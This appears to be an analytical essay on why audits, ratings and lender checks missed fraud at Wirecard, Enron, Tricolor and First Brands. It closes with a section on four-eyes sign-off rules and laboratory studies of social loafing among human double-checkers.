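Wirecard said it had promised to cover its partner firms' losses, for example when a shop failed and its customers wanted refunds, and that the money in the trust accounts secured this promise. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020) states that, according to Wirecard's books, the partners paid around €1 billion into trust accounts and €85 million into accounts at Wirecard's own bank from 2016 to 2018. KPMG could trace the €85 million on bank statements, but it received no statements for the €1 billion.

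The arrangement made little commercial sense. Martin Wambach and his colleagues examined EY's audit files for the German parliament's committee of inquiry. Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), usually called the Wambach report, points out that the partners already had several other protections against loss and that EY's files recorded no default between 2011 and 2018. Yet the security grew with the business, so Wirecard's fastest-growing line brought in hardly any cash. On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

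EY's main evidence that the trust money existed was a series of balance letters from the trustee. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) identifies the trustee as Citadelle, a Singapore firm, and the bank supposedly holding the money as OCBC. Critics fault EY for not requesting documents directly from OCBC. The auditing blog Ciferi adds that EY relied on screenshots from its client, and that OCBC later confirmed that no such trust account had ever existed.

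The trustee almost exposed the fraud in March 2016. People in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate their stories, and a Citadelle director made a statement that Wirecard's managers then rushed to explain. He later confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. EY apparently accepted this second version, although an auditor who hears two versions from a trustee has a strong reason to write to the bank.

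EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in its defence. This is a weak argument, because a bank in Singapore may disclose an account if the customer agrees in writing. The customer was the trustee, who was supposedly looking after Wirecard's money and had every reason to agree. A refusal would have been a red flag and given EY grounds to withhold a clean opinion.

Nobody seems to have examined the trustee either. KPMG asked Wirecard for evidence that it had assessed the trustee's reliability, finances or possible conflicts of interest, and received none.

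### EY's own doubts about the partners

EY did have some suspicions. In its audit of the 2014 accounts, it took the step, unusual in a routine audit, of having its own forensic specialists check whether the partner firms existed and were independent of Wirecard. One of these firms, PayEasy in the Philippines, supposedly owed Wirecard €62.5 million, about 18 per cent of everything the group was owed.

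In March 2015 an EY employee in Manila went to the address Wirecard had given for PayEasy. The building's managers said PayEasy had moved out and they did not know where. PayEasy's website did not work. The companies registry still listed it but could not confirm whether it was active, and the latest document on file dated from 2011. The phone number in that document was always busy.

On the morning of 13 March, when the last of these findings reached EY in Germany, PayEasy's financial controller sent Jan Marsalek an email blaming out-of-date public records. Marsalek forwarded it to Wirecard's finance chief, who forwarded it to EY, all in about half an hour. Wambach's team found no sign that EY checked the email's claims. EY concluded in its audit file that there were no objections.

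The same audit shows how a second piece of evidence can add nothing. PayEasy had confirmed its debt to EY to the last cent, and EY looked for an actual payment to support the confirmation. It found one of €23 million, but it came from a company in Singapore. An auditor noted that the payer was an unknown third party, and the file records no follow-up.

### The 2016 whistleblower and Project Ring

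The most serious warning came from inside EY. In early summer 2016, a partner at EY India reported a conversation with the finance chief of Hermes, a group of Indian companies that Wirecard had recently bought. According to the partner, senior Wirecard managers might hold a stake in the fund that had sold Hermes. The seller would receive up to €110 million more if Hermes met its targets, and staff were to invent revenue to meet them. The Hermes finance chief had also asked what "personal compensation" the partner would expect for approving the figures. A second EY India partner backed up the report.

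EY took the matter to Wirecard's management and supervisory boards on 8 September 2016. The finance chief offered to disclose his personal finances, but withdrew the offer four days later. That same day, the management board hired EY's forensic team to investigate, under the name Project Ring. The team therefore worked for a board whose members might be among the suspects, and it depended on those members for data and interviews.

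For months, Wirecard failed to produce reliable transaction data. On 16 March 2017 EY told the finance chief that revenue booked in 2015 and 2016 lacked proper evidence, and that it might have to qualify its audit opinion. On 29 March EY repeated the warning to the supervisory board and listed more than 20 open points.

By 4 April the forensic team had found signs that someone had deliberately inflated the Indian profits. It had not yet examined the other three allegations: the managers' stake in the fund, the instructions from Munich and the attempted bribe. EY's audit team answered seven of the forensic team's eight detailed findings by referring to discussions with the management board and others. It obtained written denials of the alleged stake in the fund from the executives and the managers one level below. The chief accountant, whom the whistleblower had accused of directing the invented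 sales, was among those who signed. EY kept Wirecard's risk rating at "moderate" and gave the group accounts a clean opinion on 5 April.

In its plan for this audit, EY had ranked management's statements below evidence from outsiders. It received some outside evidence on the eve of its opinion, when two debtors in Singapore confirmed that they owed Wirecard about €6.2 million. But the person who signed for one of them also held a post at PayEasy.

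Management promised to finish Project Ring after the audit. Marsalek tried to stop it in the autumn of 2017, and management ended it in 2018 before all the interviews were done. In its last letter, on 10 April 2018, the forensic team wrote that it had found transactions and connections that could support the allegations but had neither confirmed nor refuted them. EY's audit team recorded this as no findings that affected the accounts.

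The limits on Wambach's team are a reason for caution about some of these criticisms. The team had one month, read the files on EY's laptops in EY's Berlin office, and assumed that EY had not taken any step it had not written down. They also admitted that warning signs are hard to judge after the event. But the Project Ring files record the auditors' doubts in detail, so missing paperwork does not explain why the executives' denials were enough to settle those doubts.

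### The supervisory board

EY's warnings gave the supervisory board a chance to take over as the client for Project Ring. German law allows a supervisory board to inspect a company's books and hire its own experts. At the meeting on 5 April 2017, EY told the board that the investigation was unfinished and that management had failed to deal with matters that could threaten the company's survival. EY's handwritten note of the meeting ends with the chairman saying he was pleased with the clean opinion.

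Wirecard's supervisory board was poorly equipped to question the auditors. *Wirecard Scandal*, a forensic accounting paper from the University of Toronto (Galani, 2021), reports that the board had no audit, risk or compliance committee before early 2019, and that the same person later headed both the board and its audit committee. Wirecard also told KPMG that its executives kept no minutes of their board meetings, so the supervisory board lacked an ordinary way to follow what they did.

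For its audits of the 2015 and 2016 accounts, EY asked representatives of the supervisory board, among others, about the risk of fraud, and they considered it low. They seem to have had little to base this on except management's assurances and EY's earlier clean opinions. If so, EY and the board were relying on each other, because EY counted the board's confidence as evidence even though it came partly from EY's own opinions.

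### What KPMG could trace

In October 2019 the supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported to the board instead of to management, and it set a higher standard of proof than an ordinary audit: it tried to trace transactions back to their origin. But it still needed documents from Wirecard, which supplied some of them months late and others not at all. Nearly everything Wirecard supplied came as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. Wirecard also told KPMG that there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017, but EY handed over such minutes on 23 April 2020, four days before the date of KPMG's report.

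KPMG's description of the bookkeeping reveals a common source, meaning one document, person or dataset on which several apparently separate checks depend. Wirecard did not record individual payments into the trust accounts. Every quarter the trustee sent a letter with a single balance, and Wirecard's accountants adjusted the ledger to that figure in one entry. KPMG then compared the ledger with the balances that the trustee had confirmed to EY and found no discrepancies, but this was to be expected because the ledger balances were copied from the trustee's letters.

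The Singapore trustee resigned towards the end of 2019, just as KPMG was starting work, and stopped answering questions. The trustee recommended a law firm as its successor, and the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. KPMG again found no evidence that anyone had vetted the new trustee. Wirecard's management board did not formally appoint the law firm until February 2020, months after it had taken over.

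KPMG received copies of statements for the new accounts, which showed an opening deposit of €1,000 in each and a further payment on 16 December 2019. The accounts were in the law firm's name, and the statements did not mention Wirecard. On 4 March 2020 KPMG's investigators visited the banks, and an employee at one branch told them that the money was held for Wirecard. Later that month EY passed KPMG scans of written confirmations that seemed to come from both banks.

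| Evidence for the trust money | How it arrived | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Balance letters, 2016–2018 | From the Singapore trustee | The trustee's word, without bank statements |
| Wirecard's ledger, 2016–2018 | From Wirecard | The same balance letters |
| Bank statements, early 2020 | As electronic copies | Accounts in the new trustee's name |
| Bank confirmations, March 2020 | As scans, through EY | Signatures that KPMG had not checked with the banks' central offices |

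For 2016 to 2018, the letters and the ledger both came from the trustee, so they amounted to one piece of evidence. KPMG had no proof that the papers from 2020, which looked more independent, came from anyone other than the new trustee and the people around him. It wanted replies directly from the offices at each bank that handle such inquiries, but these had not arrived by the time it reported, supposedly because of the coronavirus pandemic.

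A test of Wirecard's sales had the same weakness. KPMG received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 and compared them with the partners' statements for that month. The totals differed by at most 0.017 per cent. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later concluded that the partner business had probably never existed, so the match shows only that the two sets of figures were consistent. KPMG had planned a first-hand check, asking a sample of shops to confirm their transactions, but had not yet carried it out.

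### How "could not verify" became "no fraud"

KPMG's main conclusion was that it could not determine whether the partner revenues existed and were correct. It called this an obstacle to the investigation. The stated scope of its work also excluded any judgement on whether the accounts as a whole were right.

At 7.52 on the morning of 28 April 2020, before KPMG's report was public, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery and nothing that would require a change to the accounts for 2016 to 2018. This was misleading because KPMG had been unable to get the evidence that would have settled the matter. The legal news service Law360 gave a similar reading that day in its headline, *KPMG Finds No Fraud In Wirecard Probe But Questions Linger* (Faulkner, 2020). Others noticed the problem immediately, including the NZ Herald, which quoted KPMG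 on the missing bank statements for about €1 billion.

Wirecard went further on 3 May, maintaining in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the partner revenues had passed verification "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". It listed the trustees' balance confirmations among the proof. KPMG had explicitly found those confirmations insufficient for its purposes, but Wirecard used the difference between a forensic investigation and an audit to present KPMG's refusal as an approval.

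The wording of KPMG's report may have made this easier. A reader looking for reassurance could find several sentences in which KPMG reported not finding certain discrepancies, and a finding that 32 of 33 listed customers appeared in company registers. The underlying mistake was to treat the absence of proof of fraud as a good result, when a company that has the money in the bank can normally prove it within days. EY's audit team had made the same mistake in 2018 with the last letter on Project Ring. The regulator, BaFin, did not file a criminal complaint against Wirecard until June, according to the timeline in Langenbucher and colleagues.

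### EY's defence

In June 2020 the two Philippine banks told EY that the confirmations were false, and on 22 June Wirecard admitted that the money was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the European securities regulator. EY has since maintained that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud, in which people in several countries and institutions worked together to deceive the auditor, and that EY itself uncovered the false confirmations. It also argued that even extensive audit procedures may fail to expose such collusion.

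Trustees, partner firms and Wirecard managers appear to have supported one another's stories, and the employee at the Philippine branch gave KPMG false information in person. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that the former head of accounting admitted forging papers in early 2020 about a €50 million payment, supposedly from a trust account. The papers went to both KPMG and EY. He denies any part in the wider fraud.

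However, the defence fits 2020 much better than earlier years. In 2020 the deceivers had to produce papers that seemed to come from a bank, and the fraud collapsed within months. Before that, they mainly needed the trustee to write letters. As far as the public evidence shows, EY did not send OCBC a request, so the deceivers never had to imitate or corrupt a bank. Collusion between Wirecard and its trustee could not have made OCBC's central office confirm an account that did not exist.

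The parliamentary committee rejected EY's account of its work. Relying mainly on the Wambach report, it concluded that EY had seriously neglected essential audit procedures, according to an English version published by European Investors. The Wambach report was classified until the newspaper Handelsblatt published it in full, and EY filed a criminal complaint over the publication, according to City A.M.'s *EY files criminal complaint over German newspaper’s leaked report*.

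KPMG's work is the best evidence on whether an auditor could have questioned the trust balances despite how well they were disguised. KPMG had advantages that EY lacked in earlier years: a forensic mandate, the supervisory board as its client and a long list of published accusations. But it also received forged documents, and within six months it had declined to confirm that the money existed because no bank had confirmed it directly.

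## Lending to and rating a company on audited accounts

Before lending to a company, a bank must judge whether the company will have enough cash to repay the loan. It starts with the audited accounts and other public filings, and it can question management privately and withhold the money until it gets answers. A rating agency makes much the same judgement for anyone who might buy the company's debt, but has no money of its own at stake.

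The three agencies that rated Enron, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, worked in similar ways, according to staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. A main analyst, helped by a junior colleague, followed perhaps 10 to 30 companies. The analyst read each company's filings, visited the company and compared the cash it generated with everything it owed, including debts outside the balance sheet. A committee of 4 to 12 people then voted on a rating. The analysts could also ask for unpublished figures from Enron, such as cash flow forecasts and the results of each business. SEC rules barred companies from giving important news to favoured outsiders first, but made an exception for rating agencies.

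Banks and rating agencies normally use the audited figures without repeating the audit. They work out what those figures mean for repayment, which includes noticing debts that the accounting rules allow a company to describe as something else.

### What Enron's raters left unread

In early 2000 all three agencies rated Enron three steps above "junk", meaning below investment grade. Enron lobbied for a higher rating and could hardly have survived a much lower one. Its last president, Greg Whalley, later told Senate staff that its business model did not exist below investment grade. The agencies therefore had more power to get answers out of Enron than almost any other outsider.

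Enron's annual report for 2000 described its dealings with Fastow's partnerships in note 16, which was very hard to follow. Analysts at Moody's and Fitch told Senate staff that they had not understood exactly what the note referred to. They cared only about the effect on cash flow, which they believed Enron had disclosed elsewhere. S&P's analysts assumed that the note referred to other Enron entities whose debt S&P had rated, and did not check.

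S&P could have corrected its mistake by reading Enron's proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before they vote. It identified Enron's finance chief as the general partner of LJM2. S&P's analysts did not read the proxy statements, and did not know what information about such deals these might add to the annual report.

The agencies also asked Enron for the results of its trading business, separate from its other wholesale activities. Enron replied that it did not have that kind of detail. Moody's chief credit officer called the information "fundamental" to a credit analysis, and a trading company that really lacked it would have been in trouble. The agencies could have threatened to withdraw their ratings, but none did, and they accepted the answer.

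When the Senate staff asked whether aggressive accounting counted against a company, the rating agencies said they relied on the auditors. But a clean audit opinion does not show a lender how close a company has come to the limits of the accounting rules. Andersen had told Enron's Audit Committee that the company's main accounting practices were high risk, but nothing in Andersen's published opinion would have alerted a rating agency.

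Ronald Barone, who oversaw S&P's work on Enron, told the senators, "We are not forensic accountants," and said that Enron had been a fraud problem and not a ratings problem. His defense had some merit, because Enron's long presentations to the agencies in 1999 and 2000 left out billions of dollars of derivatives that were in substance loans. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of gas. S&P had also done its own analysis, adding between $2 billion and $4 billion of off-balance-sheet obligations to Enron's published debts. But Barone and S&P's main Enron analyst, Todd Shipman, admitted that they had never specifically asked Enron about derivatives that worked like loans.

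Barone also argued that managers had every reason to tell S&P the truth, because the company would eventually lose its credibility if they lied. This argument is weak when the company would lose its business if the truth came out. People could also doubt Enron without inside information. In March 2001 the magazine *Fortune* asked how the company made its money, and Shipman replied, "If you figure it out, let me know." Two months later a small research firm, Off Wall Street, concluded from Enron's public figures that its trading profits were weakening.

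The Senate staff blamed the raters' incentives. Most companies are honest, so an agency can build a good record by taking accounts at face value, and it gains little from the extra work needed to catch the rare liar. The agencies also had little to fear from the courts, because American judges had treated ratings as opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech. Companies paid for their own ratings, but the staff doubted that this mattered much, because a large borrower needed a rating from one of very few agencies even if it disliked the result.

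### A loan dressed as a gas trade

Many of the derivatives missing from Enron's presentations were prepays. In an ordinary prepay, a customer pays now for gas or oil that the seller will deliver later. A power station might do this to secure its fuel. Enron's version added a bank and a small company set up for the bank's purposes, and the gas ended up where it had started. Chase, which became part of J.P. Morgan Chase in 2000, used a Jersey company called Mahonia, and Citigroup used a Cayman Islands company called Delta.

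A simplified deal with invented figures has three contracts, all signed on the same day:

1. The bank pays the vehicle $100 million for a fixed quantity of gas, which the vehicle must deliver in a year.
2. The vehicle pays Enron $100 million for the same quantity on the same date.
3. Enron agrees to buy the same quantity from the bank on that date, and to pay $106 million for it then.

| | Enron | Vehicle | Bank |
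|---|---|---|---|
| First day: bank pays vehicle | 0 | +$100 million | −$100 million |
| First day: vehicle pays Enron | +$100 million | −$100 million | 0 |
| A year later: gas | Delivers it and gets it back | Receives it and passes it on | Receives it and passes it on |
| A year later: Enron pays bank | −$106 million | 0 | +$106 million |
| Cash over the whole year | −$6 million | 0 | +$6 million |

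Enron has borrowed $100 million for a year at 6 per cent, whatever happens to the price of gas. If the gas is worth $150 million after a year, Enron delivers $150 million worth and gets the same amount back. The two deliveries also cancel if the gas is worth $60 million, so nobody needs to move any gas.

Enron instead recorded its obligation among the liabilities of its trading business and the $100 million as cash from operations. This especially helped it with rating agencies, which compared a company's cash flow with its debts. In 2002 investigators for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recalculated Enron's debt and cash flow for 2000, counting the prepays as loans. Debt rose from about $10 billion to $14 billion, and cash flow from operations fell from $3.2 billion to $1.7 billion. Cash flow was therefore about 12 per cent of debt, rather than the 32 per cent suggested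 by the published accounts.

Each contract looked like a normal trade on its own, and a reader of the accounts saw none of them. An auditor with all three contracts could have found the loan by asking who would use the gas. A rater could have asked Enron which of its trades left it owing a fixed sum regardless of prices.

Chase and Citigroup did not need to ask, because they had supplied the money and signed contracts on both sides of the circular trades. A Chase banker wrote in a 1998 internal email that Enron loved these deals because they hid debt from stock analysts. The banks later argued that the accounting was a matter for Enron and Andersen. This was a weak claim of reliance, since the banks knew that the trades amounted to a loan and the readers of Enron's accounts did not. In 2003 both banks paid to settle SEC charges that they had helped Enron mislead investors, without admitting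 or denying the charges.

Banks that made ordinary loans to Enron on the strength of its published accounts relied on figures that other banks had helped to distort. So did many of the investors who bought notes from the Yosemite trusts, which Citigroup used to raise money for some of its prepays. The notes passed much of the risk of an Enron default from Citigroup to their buyers.

### How each party's confidence supported the others

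Several of Enron's contracts contained rating triggers, which let the other party demand cash or treat Enron as in default if its credit rating fell far enough. A lender with such a clause relies on the rating agency to warn it when the borrower weakens. The agencies in turn relied on Andersen's audit.

Stock analysts relied on all of them. Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston wrote on 19 October 2001 that the LJM partnerships had received appropriate scrutiny from Enron's board, auditors and outside lawyers. When Senator Joseph Lieberman opened the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters* hearing, he recalled an analyst who had testified that the raters' confidence supported his "buy" recommendation, because they could see inside information about Enron's liabilities and he could not.

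Small investors could reason the same way about the analysts and their banks. A member of a Florida investment club that had lost money on technology stocks told American public television that the analysts "were the ones that were visiting the companies". Investors could naturally assume that a large bank had looked closely at Enron if it lent to the company, sold its securities and recommended its shares. Of the 15 analysts at major firms, 13 rated the shares a "buy" in August 2001 and all 15 did in mid-October, although the price had fallen further. Four still recommended the shares on 28 November, and one did on the day of the bankruptcy. Their employers' conflict of interest explains much of this, but the analysts could also point to other people's approval of Enron.

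In early October Enron told Moody's and S&P about the coming $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, nearly two weeks before the public heard of it. Neither seems to have pressed for an explanation. On 2 November Barone said on a public conference call that S&P was confident there were "no more surprises to come", although Enron's managers had told him they did not know what else was out there. On 19 November Enron disclosed that an S&P downgrade had made a debt of $690 million payable on demand. None of the agencies had known of this trigger or asked whether there were others. S&P reaffirmed Enron's investment-grade rating the next day.

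By then Enron was negotiating a rescue merger with Dynegy, another Houston energy company. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), Moody's thought that Enron could not remain investment grade without the merger, and that the draft terms gave Dynegy too many ways out. For example, Dynegy could withdraw if Enron's rating fell. On the evening of 7 November, Moody's decided to cut Enron to junk.

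The next morning the heads of J.P. Morgan Chase and of Citigroup's investment bank contacted Moody's, and met its analysts that afternoon. Debra Perry, Moody's senior manager on the case, said that bankers of that rank had never contacted her about a rating before. Whalley described Enron as a "bystander" in these talks. The banks and Dynegy agreed to change the merger terms, and Moody's kept Enron one step above junk. The staff found no improper influence or pressure and concluded that Moody's had acted on new information.

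That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but it means the rating depended on the merger, which Dynegy could abandon if the rating fell. All three agencies later said that only the merger had kept Enron at investment grade until 28 November. An investor who relied on the rating that month was relying mainly on a forecast that the merger would go through.

### Wirecard's lenders and its 2019 bond

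Wirecard had a €1.75 billion credit line from a group of 15 banks, including Commerzbank, ING, ABN Amro and LBBW. In 2019 it also sold bonds worth €1.4 billion. The Japanese investor SoftBank arranged to buy €900 million of these, which could be exchanged for Wirecard shares. Wirecard sold the other €500 million to institutions in September as an ordinary five-year bond paying only 0.5 per cent interest a year.

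A few weeks before that sale, Moody's had given Wirecard its first rating, Baa3, the lowest investment grade. The *Financial Times* had published its detailed allegations in January, but EY had since signed the 2018 accounts. A buyer of the bond could be reassured by the rating, the audit, the banks' credit line and SoftBank's involvement. But the rating and the loans both depended on the audited accounts, and for the trust accounts EY had relied on letters from the trustee, so these were not four separate checks on whether the money existed. SoftBank soon passed its exposure to other investors, when Credit Suisse sold them securities linked to the convertible bond.

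The lenders could have asked why a company with about €1 billion in trust accounts needed to borrow so much. A bank that doubted the answer could have refused to lend until the trustee moved part of the money to an account at that bank. This would have given the bank a first-hand check that required only a transfer. But it would also have inconvenienced an honest client, and a bank that insisted on it might have lost the business to one that did not.

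Moody's cut the rating by six steps on 19 June 2020, the day after Wirecard disclosed that EY could not confirm the trust money. It withdrew the rating on 22 June. The damage the Munich prosecutors allege is mainly €1.7 billion in bank loans and the €1.4 billion in bonds.

### Tricolor: the same car loans for several lenders

Lenders can protect themselves against misleading accounts by taking collateral, which is property they can seize if the borrower does not repay the loan. They then depend less on the borrower's profits, but they need to know that the collateral exists and that nobody else has a claim on it. In September 2025 two American companies collapsed after allegedly pledging the same assets more than once.

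Tricolor, based in Texas, sold used cars to people with poor credit and lent them the money to buy. It used these car loans as collateral for credit lines from banks and for bonds sold to investors, who expected customers' instalments to repay the bonds. Suppose such a company has car loans worth $100 million, and a bank will lend it 80 per cent of their value. If it pledges the same loans to a second bank on the same terms, it receives $160 million in total. Each bank believes its collateral is worth $20 million more than it has lent, but together the banks have lent $60 million more than the collateral is worth.

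Prosecutors allege that Tricolor did this from about 2018 under its founder and chief executive, Daniel Chu. It also allegedly altered its data so that loans that customers had stopped paying would still count as collateral. By August 2025 it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*). Tricolor had also raised more than $1.9 billion from bonds since 2020, according to the SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026). It allegedly told investors that no other lender had a claim on the loans behind the bonds. More than $945 million of this debt was outstanding when Tricolor went bankrupt.

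Lenders of this kind normally divide the checking. The borrower reports regularly on the loans and whether customers are paying. Each bank can send examiners to test a sample of these reports against contracts and payment records. Investors in the bonds have less access, and mostly depend on the reports and on the banks that arrange the sale. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup August 2026* (2026) recounts allegations that Tricolor's executives falsified the reports. Hogan Lovells' *Money For Nothing* says they also allegedly entered fake customer payments and changed the records of which lender held each loan. If so, nearly everyone was relying on the same source, Tricolor's own database.

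Even a careful examiner could have missed the double pledging. All 50 car loans in a sample might be genuine, with real cars and customers who paid on time, and still have been pledged to another bank. The lenders could have found the overlap by comparing their lists of pledged loans, for example by vehicle identification number, but each had some reason not to show its business to competitors.

By August 2025 the lenders had noticed discrepancies in the data and signs of double pledging, and an audit of the collateral was late. In a secretly recorded call that month, Chu allegedly proposed to explain the discrepancies by inventing rules that let customers postpone payments. He saw one weakness in the plan, which was that an auditor might ask to check the live record first-hand: "pull this up on your screen, right, that would be a problem".

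In another recorded call, Chu and others discussed getting a better settlement by blaming the banks for ignoring red flags. "Enron raises the blood pressure of the lender," Chu said. This suggests that he expected lenders to fear the comparison. The accusation is not evidence that the banks had ignored anything, because he had an obvious motive for making it.

### First Brands: lenders who could not see one another

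First Brands, which made car parts, had several groups of lenders. Some bought its invoices, paying cash upfront for the right to collect what a customer owed. Prosecutors allege that First Brands sold these lenders invoices that were invented, inflated or already pledged to someone else. A buyer could have caught an invented invoice by asking the customer directly whether it owed the money. To catch a real invoice that First Brands had sold twice, the buyer would also have needed to know who else had bought it.

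Another group lent against the company's stock of parts. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud*), the founder, Patrick James, controlled separate companies that borrowed money to buy parts from First Brands. These companies pledged the parts to their own lenders, although First Brands had already pledged the same parts to its main lenders and still counted them as its own. First Brands regularly sent its main lenders financial statements that left out the debts of James's companies. James allegedly routed the borrowed money so that it looked like payments from customers.

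Two lenders can count the same boxes of brake pads, so a visit to the warehouse would not have settled the matter. The lenders to James's companies could have asked the main lenders to confirm in writing that they had no claim on the parts. After the collapse, the new management found that the same stock appeared to have been counted for both groups of lenders, as Fortune (2025) reported, and that James's companies had not kept adequate books.

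First Brands has sued one of its lenders, Onset Financial, for $2.9 billion, alleging that Onset took part in the fraud. Onset replies that it was a victim, according to Law360's *USA v. JAMES* (2026). As with Enron's prepays, the question is whether the lender relied on false figures or knew enough to recognise them as false.

### Where the cases stand

Prosecutors charged four Tricolor executives, and three have pleaded guilty. The finance chief, Jerome Kollar, and a finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, did so in December 2025. The former chief operating officer, David Goodgame, pleaded guilty in June 2026, according to Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*. The founder, Daniel Chu, pleaded not guilty. In March a judge set his trial for 19 October 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tricolor Founder Daniel Chu Gets October Trial on Fraud Charges* (2026).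 In August he failed to get the most serious charge dismissed, and the SEC sued him, Kollar and Seibold.

Stephen Graham, First Brands' former finance chief, pleaded guilty in March 2026 and agreed to testify against Patrick James and his brother Edward, who deny wrongdoing. Transport Topics' *Ex‑First Brands CFO Pleads Guilty in Fraud Case* gave the brothers' trial date as 13 July. WFIW Radio reported that the defence asked to postpone the trial to early 2027 and that prosecutors objected. It lists Bank of America and Deutsche Bank among the alleged victims. It is unclear whether Chu's trial or the James brothers' has begun.

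First Brands told the bankruptcy court it had $12 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities. Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7* reports that in August 2026 a Texas judge rejected the company's plan to pay some creditors from the proceeds of future lawsuits and turned the case into a liquidation.

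## Running a second signature so that it remains a check

Banks, hospitals and companies seldom let one employee release a large payment or give a dangerous drug alone. They apply a four-eyes rule, which requires a second person to approve the action. Some actions need several approvals in order, a series called a sign-off chain. Enron's approval sheets for the LJM deals were part of such a chain, but deals closed even when signatures were late or missing. Even when every signature is present, the signers may have rubber-stamped the action, which means they approved it without an examination that could have led them to refuse. Rubber-stamping leaves the same signatures on paper as a careful check.

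### What the second person is for

A four-eyes rule is usually meant to catch honest mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong patient's name. It is also meant to deter fraud, because a thief has to deceive or recruit a colleague. And it shares responsibility, so that nobody has to make a hard decision alone and the organisation can show afterwards that two people agreed.

These aims call for different kinds of second signer. To catch a slip in a calculation, the second signer should redo it without knowing the first answer. Redoing the calculation won't expose a forged invoice, because the figures may add up. To stop the forgery, the second signer has to ask where the invoice came from and who gains from paying it, and must be free to refuse a colleague or boss.

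Shared responsibility can weaken both checks. A clerk who knows that a supervisor will look at every payment may take less care, while the supervisor assumes that the clerk has been careful. Each then relies on the other, and if the payment turns out to be wrong, each can point to the other's signature.

### Do people check less when someone else is checking?

People tend to put less effort into a task in a team than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when they did it with others. The effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task and when the two contributions duplicate each other, and many double checks meet all three conditions.

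Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin looked for the effect in a simulated chemical plant control room (*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, 2016). They had 36 people, nearly all students, do three tasks at once, one of which was to compare an automated system's decisions with the raw readings. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner was checking the same decisions and that only the team's result would count. Out of 144 decisions, the people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and those with a partner fully checked 85. Counting every decision that at least one partner had fully checked, the pairs reached only 125, which was not significantly better than one person alone.

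The automation never failed in that experiment, so it measured effort but not missed faults. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included failures. People in pairs who expected no feedback on their individual performance found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Pairs who expected individual feedback monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and the two partners together found more failures than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already found, with 46 participants, that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

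Individual feedback is therefore one of the few remedies with direct experimental support, and it costs little. But the experiments were short laboratory sessions. An employee who has approved payments for three years without getting feedback on any of them may not respond to the promise of it as a student does in an hour-long session.

### Blind and informed second checks

The partners in those experiments worked side by side. In a sign-off chain, the second person comes later and normally sees what the first decided. The alternative is a blind check, in which the second person doesn't see the first result.

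Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared informed and blind second checks in two experiments, again in the simulated plant with other tasks to do at the same time. In the informed version, second checkers saw the quality ratings of a highly reliable partner. They checked substantially less than people working alone, but did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. In the blind version, second checkers did not cut back. In both versions, first checkers kept up their effort and teams found more defects than people working alone, although loafing reduced the benefit of the informed second check.

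A later pair of experiments, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), complicates this result. They removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. Only 36 Es were hidden in the images. In the blind experiment, with 60 people, those working alone found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent. Two people who each worked alone would together have found about 65 per cent, so there was no sign of loafing.

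In the informed experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that the experimenter had scripted. The fictitious partner marked perfectly for three quarters of the session, then missed all nine remaining targets.

| Informed experiment | Seconds per image | Targets found in last quarter, out of 9 | False alarms in whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
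| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

The second inspectors spent less time than the first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms. But they found about as many of the missed targets as people working alone, and the combined result, 67 per cent, was close to that of the blind pairs. Cymek concluded that neither method was clearly better for the team.

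That comparison has a weakness, because the 67 per cent combines what real first inspectors found with what second inspectors found on unmarked images. In an ordinary informed check, the second inspector would have seen the first inspector's marks, right and wrong, and might have looked mainly at those. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a trusted colleague suddenly stops noticing things, but not how a normal informed pair performs.

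Workload may explain the difference between the two sets of experiments, since people juggling three tasks have more reason to save effort on the one somebody else has already done. The first checker's quality also seems to matter. In Conte and Jacobs (1997), people looked for errors in documents, and the second reader spent less time and missed more errors only when the first was highly reliable. This is a problem for managers, because people are most tempted to put in less effort when the first checker is very good.

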